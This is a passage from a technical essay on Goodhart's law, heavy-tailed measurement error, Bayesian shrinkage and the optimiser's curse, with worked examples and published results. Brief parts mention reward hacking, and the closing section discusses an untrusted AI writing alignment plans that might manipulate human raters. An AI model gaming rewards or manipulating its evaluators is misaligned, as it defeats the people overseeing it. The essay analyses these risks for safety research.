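At γ = 4.5 and β = 4, the indices are 3.5 and 3, and the expression is 2.10 − 2.33, which is negative, so the correlation approaches zero from above. El-Mhamdi and Hoang assume that γ is greater than β + 1 in their proof that C is positive, and the expression is zero exactly when γ = β + 1. The correlation therefore stays positive if the indices differ by less than 1 and becomes negative if they differ by more, which is the same dividing line as for the average.

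The sign changes because two effects oppose each other. Among options that pass because of a high true value, score and true value rise together. But these options score lower on average than those that pass because of a large error, exceeding t by t/(a_V − 1) rather than t/(a_X − 1). The second effect outweighs the first when the indices are far enough apart.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang conclude that if the error has a much heavier tail than the true value, optimising the score is "greatly counter-productive" to the goal. This is too strong when the error is independent of the true value, because the average true value of the selected items never falls below the pool's average.

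### Heavy-tailed value at a search engine

Internet companies test product changes with A/B tests. They show the new version to a random group of users and the old version to others, then compare the results. The measured improvement is the true improvement V plus a sampling error X. X is very nearly normal because each result is an average over millions of users. If true improvements are heavy-tailed, A/B testing belongs in the lower left cell of the first table.

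In *A/B Testing with Fat Tails* (2020), Azevedo, Deng and colleagues ask how a company should divide its users among A/B tests. Their preliminary draft, *A/B Testing* (2018), uses about 1,505 experiments on Microsoft's search engine Bing, where a typical test lasts a week and has about 20 million users. The main measure is the proportion of queries for which users found what they were looking for. To separate true effects from sampling error, Azevedo and colleagues fitted a model in which the true effects follow a Student t-distribution, whose tail is a power law with an index equal to its degrees of freedom. They estimated this index at between 1 and 2, which implies that the true effects have infinite variance.

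A later overview, *Empirical Bayes Estimation of Treatment Effects with Many A/B Tests* (Azevedo, Deng and colleagues, 2019), uses a tail index of 1.31, a scale of 0.003% for the true effects and a standard error of 0.022% for the measurement. A typical true effect is about a seventh of the standard error, too small to detect in a single test. But with these parameters, about 3 ideas in 1,000 truly improve the measure by more than five standard errors, whereas sampling error alone exceeds that level about 3 times in ten million, so a measured improvement that large is almost certainly real.

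This affects how large the tests should be. Suppose a test with n users can reliably detect only effects above some multiple of its standard error, σ/√n. The total value of the ideas it detects is then the integral of v·f_V(v) above that level. For a power law with index a_V this is proportional to

n^((a_V − 1)/2)

If a_V is below 3, the exponent is below 1, so each additional user in a test adds less value than the one before, and the company does better by spreading its users over more ideas. If a_V is 1.3 and the company splits one test into ten, each smaller test has 71% of the original's value, so the ten together are worth seven times as much as the original. If a_V is 4, each smaller test has only 3% of the original's value, and the ten together are worth a third as much as the original.

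Azevedo and colleagues prove a more careful version of this result for small tests of ideas that lose value on average if adopted untested. The company should try many ideas in small tests if the index is below 3, and run a few large tests if it is above 3. They judged Bing's average test to be larger than necessary, and estimated that Bing could run 20% more experiments by no longer filtering out ideas before testing them. The calculation assumes that the extra ideas come from the same distribution as those already tested. The draft's evidence for this is that Bing's engineers had found they were poor at predicting which ideas would work.

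The estimate of the index depends on the error being normal, and software faults can break this assumption. For example, if an experiment sends only the treated users through a redirect, their page loads more slowly and the new version looks worse than it is. A sum inherits the heavier of its two tails, so a heavy tail in the measured results could come from either the true effects or the measurement error. Azevedo and colleagues warn that a few such faults could make thin-tailed effects look heavy-tailed. They restricted their data to similar kinds of changes at Bing partly to reduce this problem, and they caution against extending the estimate to newer products or to fields such as anti-poverty programmes. However, the 2019 overview cites evidence of heavy-tailed effects at Facebook and eBay too.

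### Which tail is usually heavier?

Bing's engineers can keep the error light-tailed because they choose users at random and average over millions of them. The error in a sales figure or a learned reward isn't guaranteed to be light-tailed, and people who study Goodhart's law disagree about whether the error or the true value usually has the heavier tail in such cases.

Some expect the error to have the heavier tail. They think Goodhart's law is common in practice, and that most metrics work only because people repair them when they stop tracking the goal. They also cite reward hacking, in which a machine in training gets reward, often with very high scores, without doing what its designers wanted. But they accept that the errors may be smaller than the differences in true value if the reward model is as capable as the system it scores and its developers keep updating it with new data.

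Others expect the tails of both error and value to be extremely heavy, perhaps about equally so. They add that if error and value aren't independent, the theory predicts almost nothing, so hard selection could be catastrophic, harmless or even better than expected.

The case for heavier-tailed error is suggestive, but failed metrics attract more attention than ones that work. Reward hacking shows that very large errors exist, but the formula depends on how often they occur in the reference distribution compared with very large true values. Even if the two tails are about equally heavy, most survivors can pass because of error. Suppose both tails have index 2 and the error is twice as large in scale. P(X > t) is then four times P(V > t), and only one survivor in five has passed because of its true value, however high the threshold. The survivors' average true value still grows in proportion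 to t, so selection works well for someone who selects many times but poorly for someone who selects once.

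## How hard can one select before the true value stops rising?

The limit theorems describe the average true value of the selected options as selection becomes infinitely strict, but real selection is finite. A shop owner with thirty thousand applicants needs to know whether that is already too many. The answer depends on how large the errors get in a pool of that size, and the largest of n independent errors is a good guide to this.

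All n errors stay below a level x with probability (1 − F̄(x))ⁿ. The median of the largest error is the level where this probability is one half, so F̄ there equals 1 − 2^(−1/n), or about 0.69/n when n is large. *Preventing the Collapse of Peer Review Requires Verification-First AI* (2026) shows that this median grows like n^(1/a) for a power law with index a. The same equation gives a median of about log n + 0.37 for an exponential with rate 1 and a little less than √(2 log n) for a standard normal.

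| Error | Growth | n = 10 | n = 1,000 | n = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard normal | √(2 log n) | 1.5 | 3.2 | 4.8 |
| Exponential, rate 1 | log n | 2.7 | 7.3 | 14 |
| Power law, index 3 | n^(1/3) | 2.5 | 11 | 113 |

Suppose skill is standard normal and luck follows the power law, with a minimum of 1. Among three applicants, the greatest skill is typically about 0.8 and the greatest luck about 1.7. Among thirty thousand, the greatest skill is typically about 4.1 and the greatest luck about 35, so nobody's skill can make up for the luckiest applicant's luck.

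These growth rates also describe the limit of large n. The largest of n Weibull errors with k = ½ grows only like (log n)², yet it is larger than the power law in the table until n reaches about 17 million.

### A true value between 0 and 1

El-Mhamdi and Hoang study finite selection pressure when the true value V is spread evenly between 0 and 1. They measure the error X by its noise-to-signal ratio ε, the standard deviation of X divided by that of V. Since V and X are independent, the correlation between score and true value in the whole pool is ρ = 1/√(1 + ε²).

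The next table gives the average true value of the options kept when ρ = 0.9, computed from the exact integrals. All three errors have a standard deviation of 0.14, and the pool's average true value is 0.50.

| Fraction kept | Normal error | Exponential error | Power-law error, index 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 49% | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| 11% | 0.89 | 0.86 | 0.89 |
| 1% | 0.94 | 0.86 | 0.77 |
| 0.1% | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.65 |
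| One in a million | 0.97 | 0.86 | 0.52 |

When selecting as strictly as the top 11%, the chooser can't tell from the results that power-law error is a problem, since it even does slightly better than exponential error. With stricter selection, the results diverge quickly.

The exponential column shows the plateau described earlier (their Theorem 1). Its height is 1/(1 − e^(−λ)) − 1/λ, where λ is the rate of the error. On the plateau, the correlation between score and true value among the survivors is exactly zero. The plateau is at about 1 − 1/λ when the error is small, and barely above the pool's average of ½ when the error is very large.

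With power-law error the average rises, peaks and falls back to ½. If the error is small, a short calculation locates the peak. Let s be the amount by which an option's true value falls short of 1. The option passes when X − (t − 1) exceeds s, so an error of size X lets through every shortfall from 0 to X − (t − 1). As long as even the smallest error exceeds t − 1, the fraction kept, q, is therefore the average of X − (t − 1), and the total shortfall is half the average of its square. Dividing the second by the first gives

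average true value ≈ 1 − q/2 − Var(X)/(2q)

The term q/2 is the loss from keeping mediocre options, which would occur even with a perfect score. The last term is the loss from the error, and it grows as q shrinks. The two balance when q equals the standard deviation of X, and the average true value is then one standard deviation of X below the maximum. At ρ = 0.9, the approximation gives a peak of 0.86 at the top 14%. The true peak is 0.89 at the top 11%, because the error is not quite small enough for the approximation to be exact.

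### Why the highest scorers can be the worse options

Raising the threshold removes the options that only just passed. If those options are better on average than the ones above them, the average true value falls. This eventually happens with power-law error because worse options need larger errors to pass, and the larger the error needed, the further above the threshold the passing options land on average.

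Worse options need larger errors to reach the selection threshold. Among options that pass, exponential errors exceed the amount needed by the same average for good and bad options, while normal errors exceed it by less for worse ones. For a standard normal, errors greater than 2 exceed 2 by 0.37 on average, and errors greater than 4 exceed 4 by only 0.23.

In the power-law column of the table, a threshold of 1.16 keeps the top 8% of options. An option with the maximum true value of 1 always passes, with an average score of 1.24. An option with a true value of 0.5 passes 1.5% of the time, with an average score of 1.49 when it does. A worthless option passes 0.3% of the time, with an average score of 1.74 when it does. The shortlist is still good, with an average true value of 0.88, but its highest scores come disproportionately from its worst members.

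At lower thresholds another group of options works against this effect. Some options are good enough to pass with any error at all, and among these a higher true value does mean a higher score. The group disappears when t reaches 1 plus the smallest possible error. Theorem 4 gives the correlation between score and true value at exactly that threshold, in the limit of small error:

- −1/(a − 1) if the tail index a is above 3
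- −√((a − 2)/(2(a − 1))) if a lies between 2 and 3

Both expressions approach −½ as a approaches 3, so the correlation is most negative when a is near 3 and weaker for lighter or heavier tails.

Theorem 3 describes what happens as t keeps growing. The gap in average score between the worst and the best survivors stays at 1/(a − 1), while the spread of scores grows in proportion to t. The correlation therefore climbs back towards zero, and for a small fraction kept q it is about

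−q^(1/a) / (√12 · (a − 1) · SD(X))

where SD(X) is the error's standard deviation. For the power law in the table, this is about −0.01 at one in a million. By then the score says almost nothing about which survivor is better, and the survivors are almost as bad as the pool.

Theorem 2 covers normal value with normal error. In this case, the average true value keeps rising as selection gets harder. The correlation among survivors again tends to zero, but it stays positive and falls only like 1/(ε√(2 log(1/q))). El-Mhamdi and Hoang consider the score essentially sound as long as q stays above e^(−1/(2ε²)). At ρ = 0.99, that limit corresponds to keeping about one option in 50 billion, where the correlation is still about 0.7.

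### A rule of thumb

El-Mhamdi and Hoang turn the power-law case into practical advice: do not keep a smaller fraction than

√(1/ρ² − 1)

which is the noise-to-signal ratio ε. They put this limit at about 49% for ρ = 0.9 and 14% for ρ = 0.99. Keeping only the top 1% would require a correlation of 0.99995, which hardly any real measure could reach.

The rule was derived for a true value with an upper bound and a power-law error, and it is too cautious even in that case. The average true value peaks when q is close to the error's standard deviation, which is ε/√12, or 0.29ε, for a true value spread evenly between 0 and 1. At ρ = 0.99 the chooser can select as narrowly as about the top 4%, and selecting the top 1% requires a ρ of about 0.9994. At ρ = 0.9, stopping at 49% gives an average true value of 0.74 when 0.89 was available, which loses more than a third of the possible gain.

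(The paper misstates several conversions between ε and the scale of the error. In Theorem 1, for example, it multiplies by √12 where it should divide. The formulas in terms of λ are correct.)

The rule fits other cases even less well. Under normal error no fraction is too small, and under exponential error selecting harder than necessary wastes effort but does no damage. When the true value also follows a power law, the decline can start extremely late. El-Mhamdi and Hoang compute an example with index 6 for the true value and 2.5 for the error, at ε = 1/256. The rule puts the stopping point at one candidate in 256, but in their example the true value starts to fall only near one in 2²², about four million.

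Even that figure may be too low. Their formula for the scale of the error in this case is inverted, and if they used it for the plot, the actual noise-to-signal ratio was about 0.14. For a true ratio of 1/256, the principle of a single big jump implies a turning point near one in 2⁴³. Either way, the correlation in the pool is not enough to determine where to stop, because the same ρ is compatible with a turning point at the top tenth, at one in several million, or with none at all.

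### A second rise?

El-Mhamdi and Hoang could not derive the curve for lognormal error, which is heavy-tailed, so they computed it numerically, again with a true value between 0 and 1. At ε = ¼ the average true value rose, fell, and rose again, higher than before. They call this a "double descent", after a pattern in machine learning where a model's test error falls, rises and falls again as the model grows. At ε = 1/16 the curve never fell, but its rise slowed and then sped up again. They had no proof and warned that their program was handling very small numbers imprecisely.

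The second rise cannot last, because the theorem of Kwa and colleagues for subexponential error implies that the average returns to ½. The hazard rate gives a stronger reason to doubt the rise. A lognormal's hazard rate rises to a single peak and then falls. Once t − 1 is past that peak, every increase in t shifts weight from better options to worse ones, so the average falls. With the parameters Kwa and colleagues used for ε = ¼, this applies to every threshold above about 3.5.

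Rounding could produce the rise. The program computed the tail of the error as ½ minus a number very close to ½, and a computer rounds such a difference to zero once it drops below about 10⁻¹⁶. This happens first for the worst options, since they need the largest errors to pass. The program then gives them zero probability of passing, and the computed average climbs towards 1. El-Mhamdi and Hoang repeated the computation with 10,000 evenly spaced true values and got similar curves, but the problem would remain if they used the same formula for the tail.

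### Weak, strong and benign

Researchers have named these outcomes, but they don't all use the names in the same way. El-Mhamdi and Hoang use "weak" for a correlation among the top candidates that goes to zero and "strong" for one that turns negative.

Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, look mainly at the average true value. They call the law benign if the correlation tends to zero but the average true value still goes to its maximum. They call it weak if the average stays below some level that is less than the maximum, and strong if the average goes to its minimum. They say there is no Goodhart effect if the average goes to its maximum and the correlation stays positive.

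| Independent value and error | El-Mhamdi and Hoang | Majka and El-Mhamdi |
|---|---|---|
| Both normal | Very weak | Benign |
| Bounded value, exponential error | Weak | Weak |
| Bounded value, power-law error | Strong | Weak |
| Both power laws, value with the heavier tail | None | None |

The third row causes confusion. With independent error, the average true value never drops below the pool's average, so a strong effect in Majka and El-Mhamdi's sense is impossible unless the pool is already at its minimum. A reader who applies their definition of "strong" to El-Mhamdi and Hoang's theorem would conclude that selection drives the true value to its worst level, when it actually returns it to the pool's average.

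*Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) adds a third usage. Its strong regime requires both a negative correlation and an average true value that falls under further optimisation. This describes the power-law case well once it has passed its peak.

### Can anyone find the turning point in advance?

Maier and colleagues argue that the true goal of a general-purpose AI system cannot be expressed mathematically, so nobody can determine the tail of the error. They conclude that developers should limit optimisation on principle.

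In the basic model this is too pessimistic, because the scores themselves carry some information. Suppose V is normal. For a normal variable with mean zero, the average of V·g(V) equals Var(V) times the average slope of g. Taking g(v) = F̄(t − v), the chance that an option with true value v passes, gives

E[V | U > t] = E[V] + Var(V) · r_U(t)

where r_U is the hazard rate of the score. The average true value therefore peaks exactly where the hazard rate of the score peaks, and the chooser can estimate that from the scores alone.

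When true value is standard normal and the error follows a power law with index 3, the average true value of the selected items peaks at 1.3 standard deviations above the pool average, when the top 8% are kept. It falls to about 0.75 when only the top 1% are kept. With an exponential error of rate 1, this average never exceeds 1.0, so someone who keeps the top 8% does better with the heavy-tailed error.

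The formula assumes that the true value is normally distributed and the error is independent of it, and scores cannot confirm either assumption. Dependence between the two can itself create turning points. The formula also requires enough scores from beyond the peak to show that the hazard rate has started to fall. Maier and colleagues are therefore right about the cases that worry them most, in which developers know little about the distribution of true value and have no reason to expect independence.

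*Whether or Where?* (2026) simulates best-of-n selection with n up to 512, a true value spread evenly over a bounded range, and six levels of correlation between score and true value. Under normal error, the true value kept rising throughout. Under Laplace error, which has exponential tails on both sides, it levelled off and never clearly declined. Under Student t error with tail indices of 2.5, 3, 4 and 6, it eventually fell at all six correlations. A higher correlation moved the turning point and made the decline shallower.

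At index 10 the results were borderline, and at index 30 the true value was still rising at n = 512. Both errors follow power laws, so with enough candidates the average true value must eventually fall back to its starting level. Someone who never draws more than a few hundred candidates could treat an error with index 30 as normal without loss.

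## What should a reasoner conclude from an extremely high estimate?

Thresholds and best-of-n select from a pool of options, but often someone has just one option and its score, and wants to know what to believe about it. Suppose skill has a standard deviation of 1 unit of sales, and the shop owner reads that one applicant sold 10 units more than average. How much of that difference should the owner attribute to skill?

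Bayes' rule gives the answer if the owner knows the density of the error, f_X, and the prior, which is the distribution of true value before anyone sees a score. An option with true value v gets the score u exactly when its error is u − v. After seeing the score, the owner should therefore spread belief over the possible true values in proportion to

f_V(v) · f_X(u − v)

This is the posterior distribution, and its mean, E[V | U = u], is the owner's best single guess of V. The formula has the same form as the weight used for threshold selection, but uses the error's density instead of its tail function.

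### A fixed discount when everything is normal

Neyman (2023), in *How much do you believe your results?*, imagines a government official who runs randomised trials of two thousand health interventions. The interventions' true quality is standard normal, and each trial adds a normal error with standard deviation 1. The trials are unbiased, so repeated trials of one intervention would average out at its true quality. But an intervention that scores 4 has an expected quality of only 2. This expectation is an average over the interventions that might have scored 4, not over repeated trials of one intervention, and on average luck contributed as much to their scores as quality did.

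Statisticians call this kind of discount shrinkage. When value and error are both normal, the fraction that remains is, as before, the value's share of the total variance. If the trials are smaller and their error has standard deviation 3, the fraction drops to one tenth, and a score of 10 implies an expected quality of 1, which is the 84th percentile in Neyman's example.

The discount is large, but a higher score still means a higher expected value, even though the top scorer is rarely the best option. Lewis (2014), in *Why the tails come apart*, gives the example of tennis, where the players with the fastest serves are good but not the best. He attributes this to the small number of people at the extreme. Suppose intelligence and conscientiousness are independent, normally distributed and equally important for getting rich. People three standard deviations above the mean in intelligence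 are about forty times as common as people four above it, so some of them will also be unusually conscientious, and the richest of them will be richer than the few people at four. If score and true value are jointly normal with any correlation below 1, the chance that the top scorer is also the best option approaches zero as the pool grows. As Lewis says, the top scorer is still the best choice, because nobody knows which of the others is better.

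Lewis overstates the discount. He writes that if a factor explains half the variance in an outcome (an R² of 0.5), someone four standard deviations above the mean on the factor should be two above it on the outcome. As a commenter on Neyman's essay pointed out, the multiplier is the correlation, which is √0.5 or about 0.71, so the right figure is 2.8. Neyman's factor of one half is correct because he measures score and quality in the same units, and the score has the larger standard deviation.

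*When is Goodhart catastrophic?* observes that Lewis's argument implicitly assumes something close to a normal distribution. If true value follows a power law and error is normal, the best option in a large pool leads the runner-up by far more than any error, so the option with the highest estimate is almost always the best.

### When an extreme score teaches almost nothing

Now let the error be heavy-tailed and the prior normal. Dividing the posterior by f_X(u), which does not depend on v, leaves

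f_V(v) · f_X(u − v) / f_X(u)

If the error follows a power law, a lognormal or a heavy-tailed Weibull distribution, its density becomes so flat far out that the ratio f_X(u − v)/f_X(u) tends to 1 for every fixed v as the score u grows. The owner's belief about the applicant therefore returns to the prior f_V(v), and the expected value returns to the prior mean. Under a power-law error with index 3, for instance, a score of 100 is weaker evidence of skill than a score of 10.

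Statisticians knew this long before anyone applied it to Goodhart's law. Bruno de Finetti wrote about the Bayesian treatment of outliers in 1961. Philip Dawid's *Posterior Expectations for Large Observations* (1973) gave conditions on the prior and error under which an observation loses all influence as it grows. Anthony O'Hagan (1979) considered samples of several observations and distinguished error distributions that can lead a reasoner to reject an outlier from those that never do. *Simple proof of robustness for Bayesian heavy-tailed linear regression models* (2025) places Dawid's and O'Hagan's papers at the start of a line of research called "resolution of conflict", which has since moved on to regression. *Modelling conflicting information using subexponential distributions and related classes* (Andrade and Omey, 2012) connects this research to the class of distributions that Kwa and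 colleagues rely on.

Suppose three independent records put an applicant's skill at 0.5, 1 and 30, and the owner starts with no firm opinion. Under normal error the best guess is the average, 10.5, which is far from all three records. Under heavy-tailed error it is close to the estimate from the first two records alone. O'Hagan and Pericchi (2012), in *Bayesian heavy-tailed models and conflict resolution*, review fifty years of such results. They find that as the conflict between two sources of information grows, heavy-tailed models typically favour one and reject the other, wholly or in part. They also warn that the proofs fall far short of covering models as complex as those in everyday use.

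The prior is one of the sources, so the owner can reject it too. If V follows a power law with index 3 and the error is standard normal, the expected true value at a high score u is about u − 4/u, so the owner takes a score of 10 to mean a true value of about 9.6. With exponential error and a normal prior, the owner partially rejects the score. This produces the plateau described earlier, where every sufficiently high score leads to the same belief.

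If the true value and the error have the same heavy-tailed distribution, an extremely high score is equally likely to come from a high true value or a large error. Suppose both follow a Student t-distribution with 3 degrees of freedom, centred at 0, and they add up to a score of 20. By symmetry, the expected true value is 10, but the posterior density at 10 is only 1/77 of its height at 0 or 20. A reasoner should therefore conclude that the true value is probably either ordinary (near 0) or extraordinary (near 20), not close to the expected value.

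### When is a higher score always better news?

Whether a reasoner can ever be right to think less of an option because it scored higher depends on whether the error's density is log-concave. A density f_X is log-concave if the slope of log f_X never increases as x increases. For a standard normal, log f_X is a downward parabola, so its slope falls steadily. For an exponential, it is a straight line, so its slope is constant. For a power law, the slope is −(a + 1)/x, which rises towards zero as x increases, so a power law is not log-concave.

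A higher score never lowers belief in V, whatever the prior, exactly when the error density is log-concave. To see why, take two possible true values, v and a better one v′. Seeing the score u multiplies the odds of v′ against v by the likelihood ratio

L(u) = f_X(u − v′) / f_X(u − v)

The slope of log L(u) is the slope of log f_X at u − v′ minus its slope at u − v. Since v′ is larger than v, u − v′ lies further left, where the slope of log f_X is at least as great because f_X is log-concave. So L(u) never falls as u rises. Because this holds for every pair of true values, the probability that V exceeds any given level never falls either.

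For the converse, suppose log f_X is not concave. Then there are two true values and two scores for which L is smaller at the higher score. A reasoner whose prior allows only those two true values will think worse of the option after the higher score than after the lower one. So no condition weaker than log-concavity works for every prior.

Paul Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981) proves the general result that one signal is better news than another under every prior exactly when the likelihood ratios favour the better state. Bradley Efron had proved a related theorem in 1965, which implies that if value and error both have log-concave densities, a higher total is evidence that both are higher, so a better score suggests both more skill and more luck.

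A log-concave density falls at least as fast as some exponential in its tail, so no heavy-tailed error is log-concave. Many light-tailed errors aren't either. Suppose sales figures are exact, except that for one applicant in a hundred a clerk has added a false delivery of 10 units. This error can't exceed 10, so it is light-tailed. An applicant who scores 9 either has a skill of 9, which is practically impossible under a standard normal prior, or has a skill of −1 and a false delivery. The owner should conclude that the applicant is worse than average. This is consistent with the earlier result that, when error is independent of skill, options above a threshold are at least as good on average as the pool. That result doesn't extend to options with an exact score, but it still holds for applicants who score above 9, whose average skill is 0.29.

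(Thresholds have a version of the rule too. Raising the threshold never lowers the survivors' average, whatever the prior, exactly when the error's hazard rate never falls.)

For one particular prior the requirement can be milder. If V is normal,

E[V | U = u] = E[V] − Var(V) · (slope of log f_U at u)

where f_U is the density of the scores. Expected value then rises with the score wherever the scores themselves have a log-concave density, and someone with enough scores can check that directly.

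### One bad figure in a hundred

A more realistic clerk makes mistakes of all sizes. Suppose skill is standard normal and 99% of the errors are normal with standard deviation 1. The other 1% come from botched bookkeeping and are normal with standard deviation 10. The owner can't tell which figures the clerk botched.

The expected skill is u/2 if the figure is sound and u/101 if it is botched. The owner doesn't know which it is, so has to average the two, weighting each by its probability given the score. A score of u = 5 is 64 times as likely to come from a botched figure as from a sound one, which reduces the odds in favour of a sound figure from 99 to 1 to about 1.5 to 1. The chance that the figure is sound is then 61%, and the expected skill is 0.61 × 2.5 + 0.39 × 0.05 = 1.53.

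| Score | Chance that the figure is botched | Expected true value | Expected true value if the owner assumes normal error with the same variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.4% | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| 4 | 7% | 1.87 | 1.34 |
| 5 | 39% | 1.53 | 1.67 |
| 6 | 91% | 0.34 | 2.01 |
| 8 | 99.99% | 0.08 | 2.68 |
| 10 | nearly 100% | 0.10 | 3.34 |

The expected value peaks at 1.90, when the score is about 4.3. If one applicant scored 4 and another scored 10, the owner should hire the one who scored 4.

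This error is formally light-tailed, but over any range that matters it behaves as if it were heavy-tailed. Far enough out, it is a normal error with standard deviation 10, so by the limit theorem for light-tailed error, the expected true value eventually rises without bound. The last row of the table shows the rise starting. But the expected value gets back to 1.90 only at a score of about 192, which is 19 standard deviations out even among botched figures, and no pool of applicants will ever contain such a score. Selecting by threshold also fails at high scores. The average true value of the applicants kept peaks at 1.45 when the owner keeps about the top 2%, and falls to 0.13 at a threshold of 6.

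Neyman gets a similar curve by supposing that the official doesn't know how noisy each trial was. If half the trials have error with standard deviation 1 and half have 3, the expected quality rises to 0.64 at a score of about 2.6, dips to 0.52 near 4.5, and then climbs again. It climbs because no trial in this model is noisier than 3, so an even higher score can't make the trial look any noisier. Neyman then lets the standard deviation of the error follow a lognormal distribution, which has no upper limit. In that calculation, expected quality peaks at 0.57 at a score of about 2.8 and never rises again. A quality of 0.57 is roughly the 72nd percentile, so the best of four interventions picked at random would probably be better.

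These numbers depend on a normal prior for quality. One commenter objected that the essay makes its choice of distributions look inevitable, and Neyman lists fatter tails for both quality and noise as an open question.

### The optimiser's curse

Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, consider a decision maker who estimates the value of several options, takes the estimates at face value and chooses the option with the highest one. On average, the chosen option turns out worse than its estimate, even if every estimate is unbiased.

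Let v* be the true value of the best option. That option's estimate averages v*, and the winning estimate is at least as high, so the winning estimate averages at least v*. The winning option is worth at most v*. The average disappointment is the average amount by which the winning estimate exceeds the winning option's value, and it is positive whenever errors can sometimes change the winner. The argument holds for errors with any distribution, correlated or not.

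Smith and Winkler's correction of 2007 gives figures for three options whose estimates have standard normal errors:

| Gap between neighbouring true values | Chance of choosing the best option | Average disappointment |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 0.85 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.54 |
| 2 | 92% | 0.21 |
| 3 | 98% | 0.07 |

With a gap of 1, the decision maker usually chooses correctly but should still expect to be disappointed by half a standard deviation. (The original paper printed 0.22 because of a mistake in the simulation, which a reader, Tim Nieman, noticed.) More options make the curse worse. If all the options are equally good, the average disappointment is the average of the largest error, and *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* puts this at about two standard deviations for thirty options with normal error. If the errors followed a power law with index 3, it would grow like the cube root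 of the number of options.

The owner can correct for this by replacing each score u with its posterior mean, E[V | U = u], and choosing the applicant with the highest one. Given all the scores, the posterior mean is the expected true value of every applicant, including the winner, so the winner's true value equals its estimate on average. The owner needs no extra correction for the number of applicants, because shrinkage has already discounted each score for luck. Neyman similarly argues that an official who ran only one trial should still expect the true effect to be half the measured effect.

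When every option has the same prior and the same log-concave error, shrinkage lowers the expected quality of the top option but doesn't change the ranking. It improves choices only when the estimates differ in reliability or the error isn't log-concave. Neyman illustrates differing reliability with a thousand trials whose error has standard deviation 1 and a thousand whose error has standard deviation 3. The ten interventions with the highest raw scores all come from the noisy trials, and their true quality averages about 0.8. The ten with the highest expected quality all come from the precise trials, and their true quality averages about 1.9. Even if the interventions in the noisy trials were better by one standard deviation on average, the most promising intervention would still probably come from a precise trial.

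The reasoner needs a prior, and a hierarchical Bayesian model can provide one by treating the options as draws from a common population and estimating that population from all the scores together. Gelman (2026), in *The optimizer's curse*, notes that Smith and Winkler's paper and one he co-wrote a year later both use such models. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (2025) proposes a shrinkage method of this general kind for companies that run many experiments and launch the winners.

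### Assuming the wrong error

The guarantee of no disappointment holds only if the reasoner has the right distributions. Suppose the owner in the botched-figures example has the correct prior and the correct error variance, 1.99, but wrongly assumes that the error is normal. The owner then estimates the true value as 1/2.99 of every score, or about a third. As the last column of the table on botched figures shows, the owner is too sceptical of scores around 4 and far too trusting of scores above 6.

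Among a thousand applicants, the top score is typically about 15. The owner hires that applicant and expects a skill of 5, when the correct expectation is 0.15. The optimiser's curse returns at nearly full strength despite the shrinkage. Shrinking all the scores by a larger fixed proportion would reduce the disappointment but not improve the choice, because the same applicant would still rank first. An owner who used the right error distribution would hire someone who scored around 4 and had an expected skill of almost 1.9.

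The opposite mistake, suspecting errors that don't occur, does less harm in this example. Suppose the clerk never botches a figure, but the owner believes that 1% are botched. The top score among a thousand applicants is then typically 4.5, and the owner will usually hire that applicant or another who scored nearly as high. Suspicion does much more harm when true value is heavy-tailed. With normal error and a power-law prior of index 3, a score of 10 implies a skill of about 9.6, compared with 0.10 in the table, and an owner who rejects that score loses the best applicant in the pool.

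Some evidence supports heavy-tailed priors even in medicine, where Neyman's essay is set. Another commenter on the essay reports that a Cauchy distribution fits well as a prior for more than 20,000 effects, each divided by its standard error, from the database of Cochrane, which reviews medical trials. The commenter concludes that readers should shrink small effects heavily and very large ones hardly at all. With a Cauchy prior and standard normal error, a score of 10 shrinks only to about 9.8. But a standard error measures only sampling error. If a badly run trial can produce a huge effect, an analysis that assumes normal error will treat it as real and make the prior's tail heavier.

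Fúquene, Cook and Pericchi point out, in a discussion of clinical trials, that people often know a good deal about the location and scale of a prior but very little about its tails, even though the tails decide the outcome when prior and data conflict. They recommend heavy-tailed priors, which lose influence when the data contradict them, and call the usual light-tailed ones "dogmatic". The shop owner can follow this advice when choosing a prior, but also needs to know the tail of the error, which is just as hard to learn. If the owner audits fifty sales figures to find out how large the errors are, there is a 61% chance that none of them is botched, and the owner would then have every reason to conclude that the errors are normal.

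## What happens when the error depends on the true value?

If an audit finds a few badly wrong sales figures, it matters whose figures they are. If the clerk makes mistakes at random, the error is independent of skill. But weak applicants have the most reason to inflate their sales, and if large errors occur mainly among them, an extremely high figure is a sign of low skill. In that case, the selected applicants are no longer guaranteed to be at least as good on average as the pool.

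The main objection to the theory of independent error is that a proxy's error usually depends on the true value. A proxy tracks the goal under ordinary conditions but stops tracking it under unusual ones, and hard selection favours the unusual ones. On this view, how heavy the error's tail is matters less than where the large errors occur.

### Rating plans for AI safety

The essay *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* applies its theorem to a case where this objection is especially serious. Suppose people ask an AI system they don't trust to write plans for alignment research (research on making AI systems pursue the goals people intend). The essay models this as drawing random 10,000-bit documents and keeping one that a human rates very highly. V is the plan's true quality, U is the rating, and X is the rater's error.

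If V and X were independent, arbitrarily strong selection would beat a random plan only if X's tail were not much heavier than V's. Thomas and Kwa don't know which kind of tail V has, so they recommend making X light-tailed. They write that, to the extent that the model is accurate, much of the alignment problem reduces to finding an evaluator that has light-tailed errors, can judge very complicated plans, and isn't itself dangerous. They link this to John Wentworth's disagreement with Paul Christiano and Jan Leike about whether evaluating such plans is much easier than producing them.

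They also say that independence fails here. Complicated plans tend to have larger effects on the world and to be harder to judge, so both the true value V and the error X vary more among them. Selecting for high ratings therefore favours complicated plans, which does harm if they are worse than average. Dependence can also help, because some very good plans are easy to evaluate. For example, a machine can check a formal proof efficiently.

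A review posted under the essay makes this point more strongly with an analogy. Smiles on human-looking faces normally indicate happy people, but they wouldn't in a world with far more lifelike dummies than people. Similarly, an intelligent expert who reads an ordinary research plan will usually judge it well, but that judgment stops being reliable if the plan contains "superhumanly clever manipulation and psychological warfare". The reviewer doesn't expect the resulting error to behave like independent noise at all.

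One of the essay's authors had already explained the choice in the discussion. Earlier researchers had shown that optimising one goal can be disastrous for another, and Thomas and Kwa wanted to show that optimisation can fail even when error and value are independent. They would have had to assume some dependence to get a result worse than the starting level, and they couldn't find a simple form of it. The author conceded in the same reply that failures in unusual regions are probably more important overall.

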